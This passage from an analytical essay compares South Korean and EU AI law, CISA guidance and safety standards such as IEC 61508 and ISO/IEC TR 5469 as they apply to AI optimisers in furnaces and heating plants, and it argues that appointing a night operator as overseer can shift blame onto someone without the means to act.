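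South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is also binding. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, one of which is energy supply. The classification doesn't depend on whether the AI is a safety component, so an optimiser at a heating plant might qualify more easily than in Europe. AI controlling a steel furnace again looks likely to fall outside the category, since the furnace doesn't supply energy.

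The Korean law requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI, along with risk management, explanations of results and documentation. But these duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A plant that buys a model to run its own boiler is probably a user, so it would have no duties like those in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a power company.

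The guidance on AI in industrial control from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and allied agencies is advisory, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. But its recommendations on alternative sensors, an off switch for the AI and separate logs are closer to what a control room needs than either law. It applies equally to efficiency optimisers and safety components, and an owner can make much of it enforceable through the purchase contract.

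### Standards for AI in safety functions

Engineering standards, a third kind of document, bind a plant only when a law, permit or contract requires it, as happens with burner codes in many places. Inspectors and courts may still use standards that aren't binding to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

Existing safety standards were written for logic that engineers can specify and check. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which the process-industry standard IEC 61511 builds, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety systems of SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, divides uses of AI more finely into AI that forms part of a safety function, AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly, and AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect the function.

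A furnace optimiser normally belongs in the middle group. It has no access to the trips, but it can change how often they activate by running the fire closer to the limit. This group describes the optimiser better than the AI Act does, because under the Act it either is a safety component or is not.

The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can deal with it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. A short decision tree that an engineer can read might be in the first class, but a deep network that analyses video of flames would not. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a plant can't comply with it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples. Until an owner has accepted requirements of that kind to follow, keeping learned models out of the safety function is much easier to defend than certifying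 one for it.

### Blame without the means to act

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows why the system failed. They argue that responsibility must rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy such technology, not with workers.

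A board operator could end up in the same position. Suppose a plant names the night operator as overseer of a closed-loop model, has the operator sign a training form, and then assigns the operator two more furnaces. After an explosion, the form would show that the operator was responsible for stopping the model, but not that the operator had eight seconds to do so and was looking at another furnace. Gaube and colleagues warn about an illusion of control, and a legal duty to appoint an overseer can make that illusion look official.

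Defenders of the Act can argue convincingly that it does more than create a scapegoat. Article 14 binds the supplier and Article 26 the employer, and both face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable, although an individual may still be liable under national criminal law. In the night operator's case, the employer arguably broke Article 26 by withholding the necessary support.

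Article 26 is weak evidence that the operator will have the means to act, because it sets no minimum crew, no maximum number of furnaces per overseer and no time within which an overseer must be able to respond. The requirement on automation bias is also weak. A supplier could claim to have met it by putting a warning in a manual, but in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most students given only a warning still missed the aid's first failure. Drills with injected faults would be far better evidence, but the requirement doesn't mention them.

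The reply also works only where the duties apply. Neither article covers an optimiser that isn't a safety component, and the machinery rules need not include the employer's duties. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work fills part of this gap. It requires employers to assess and prevent risks whatever the technology, and under it workers' own obligations don't reduce the employer's responsibility. The directive already applies to every furnace in this comparison, including those whose models will never be classed as high-risk under the AI Act.
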